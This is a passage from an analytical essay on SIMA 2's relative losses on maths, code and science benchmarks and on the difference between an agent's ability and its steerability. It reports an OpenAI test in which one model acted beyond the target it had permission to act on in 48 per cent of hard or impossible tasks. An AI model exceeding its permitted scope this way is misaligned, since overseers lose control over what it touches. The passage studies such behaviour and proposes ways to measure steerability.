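These losses are relative to Gemini's score, so if Gemini had solved 60 per cent of the mathematics problems, SIMA 2 would have solved about 45 per cent after supervised training and 51 per cent after reinforcement learning.

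The team calls the losses minor, but it is hard to call the loss of a quarter of the mathematics score, or nearly a fifth of the science score, minor. The description is fair for code, where the loss is small, and in comparison with a model that can no longer hold a conversation. The science figure also understates the damage, because the questions have four options and a model that guesses gets 25 per cent. If Gemini started at 65 per cent, 40 points above guessing, a relative loss of 19.5 per cent would bring it down to about 52 per cent, only 27 points above guessing. It would have lost nearly a third of its advantage over guessing.

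The team also writes that reinforcement learning caused no significant further decline. This is true on average, since the mean loss went from 15.3 to 14.4 per cent, but performance recovered in mathematics and fell further in code and science. Some of these changes may be noise, particularly in mathematics, because a year's AIME papers contain only 30 problems.

None of the three tests measures how well SIMA 2 understands a player's request, and an agent doesn't need competition mathematics to fetch water. The losses matter more if a player wants the same agent to plan a complicated building. The SIMA Team's other design, in which Gemini Pro plans and SIMA 2 acts, avoids much of this loss because the planner has had no gameplay training.

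### An agent that can act and an agent that people can steer

An agent may become much better at acting without becoming easier to direct. A simple comparison separates the two. Let A and B be different tasks that an agent could do in the same scene:

ability = P(does A | told to do A)

steerability = P(does A | told to do A) − P(does A | told to do B)

An agent that does A 90 per cent of the time whatever anyone tells it has an ability of 0.9 and a steerability of zero. Steerability can't exceed ability, so an agent that completes 7 per cent of its tasks can't have a steerability above 0.07 on average, however well it understands the requests. Gameplay training raises this limit, but the agent still has to learn to make its actions depend on the requests.

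Steering an agent also includes setting limits that it respects when they get in its way. OpenAI tested whether its models would act beyond the target they had permission to act on when a task was difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in the released product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The more capable model was also easier to keep within limits in this comparison, though OpenAI ran the test itself. The true rate for GPT-6 Astra may also be above zero. If the test had 100 independent trials, for example, a score of zero would still be consistent with a rate of up to about 3 per cent.

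A counterfactual test on ARC-AGI-3 could measure whether instructions steer an agent's actions. The experimenter would load the same level twice, telling the agent to finish it in one run and to stop just before the exit in the other.
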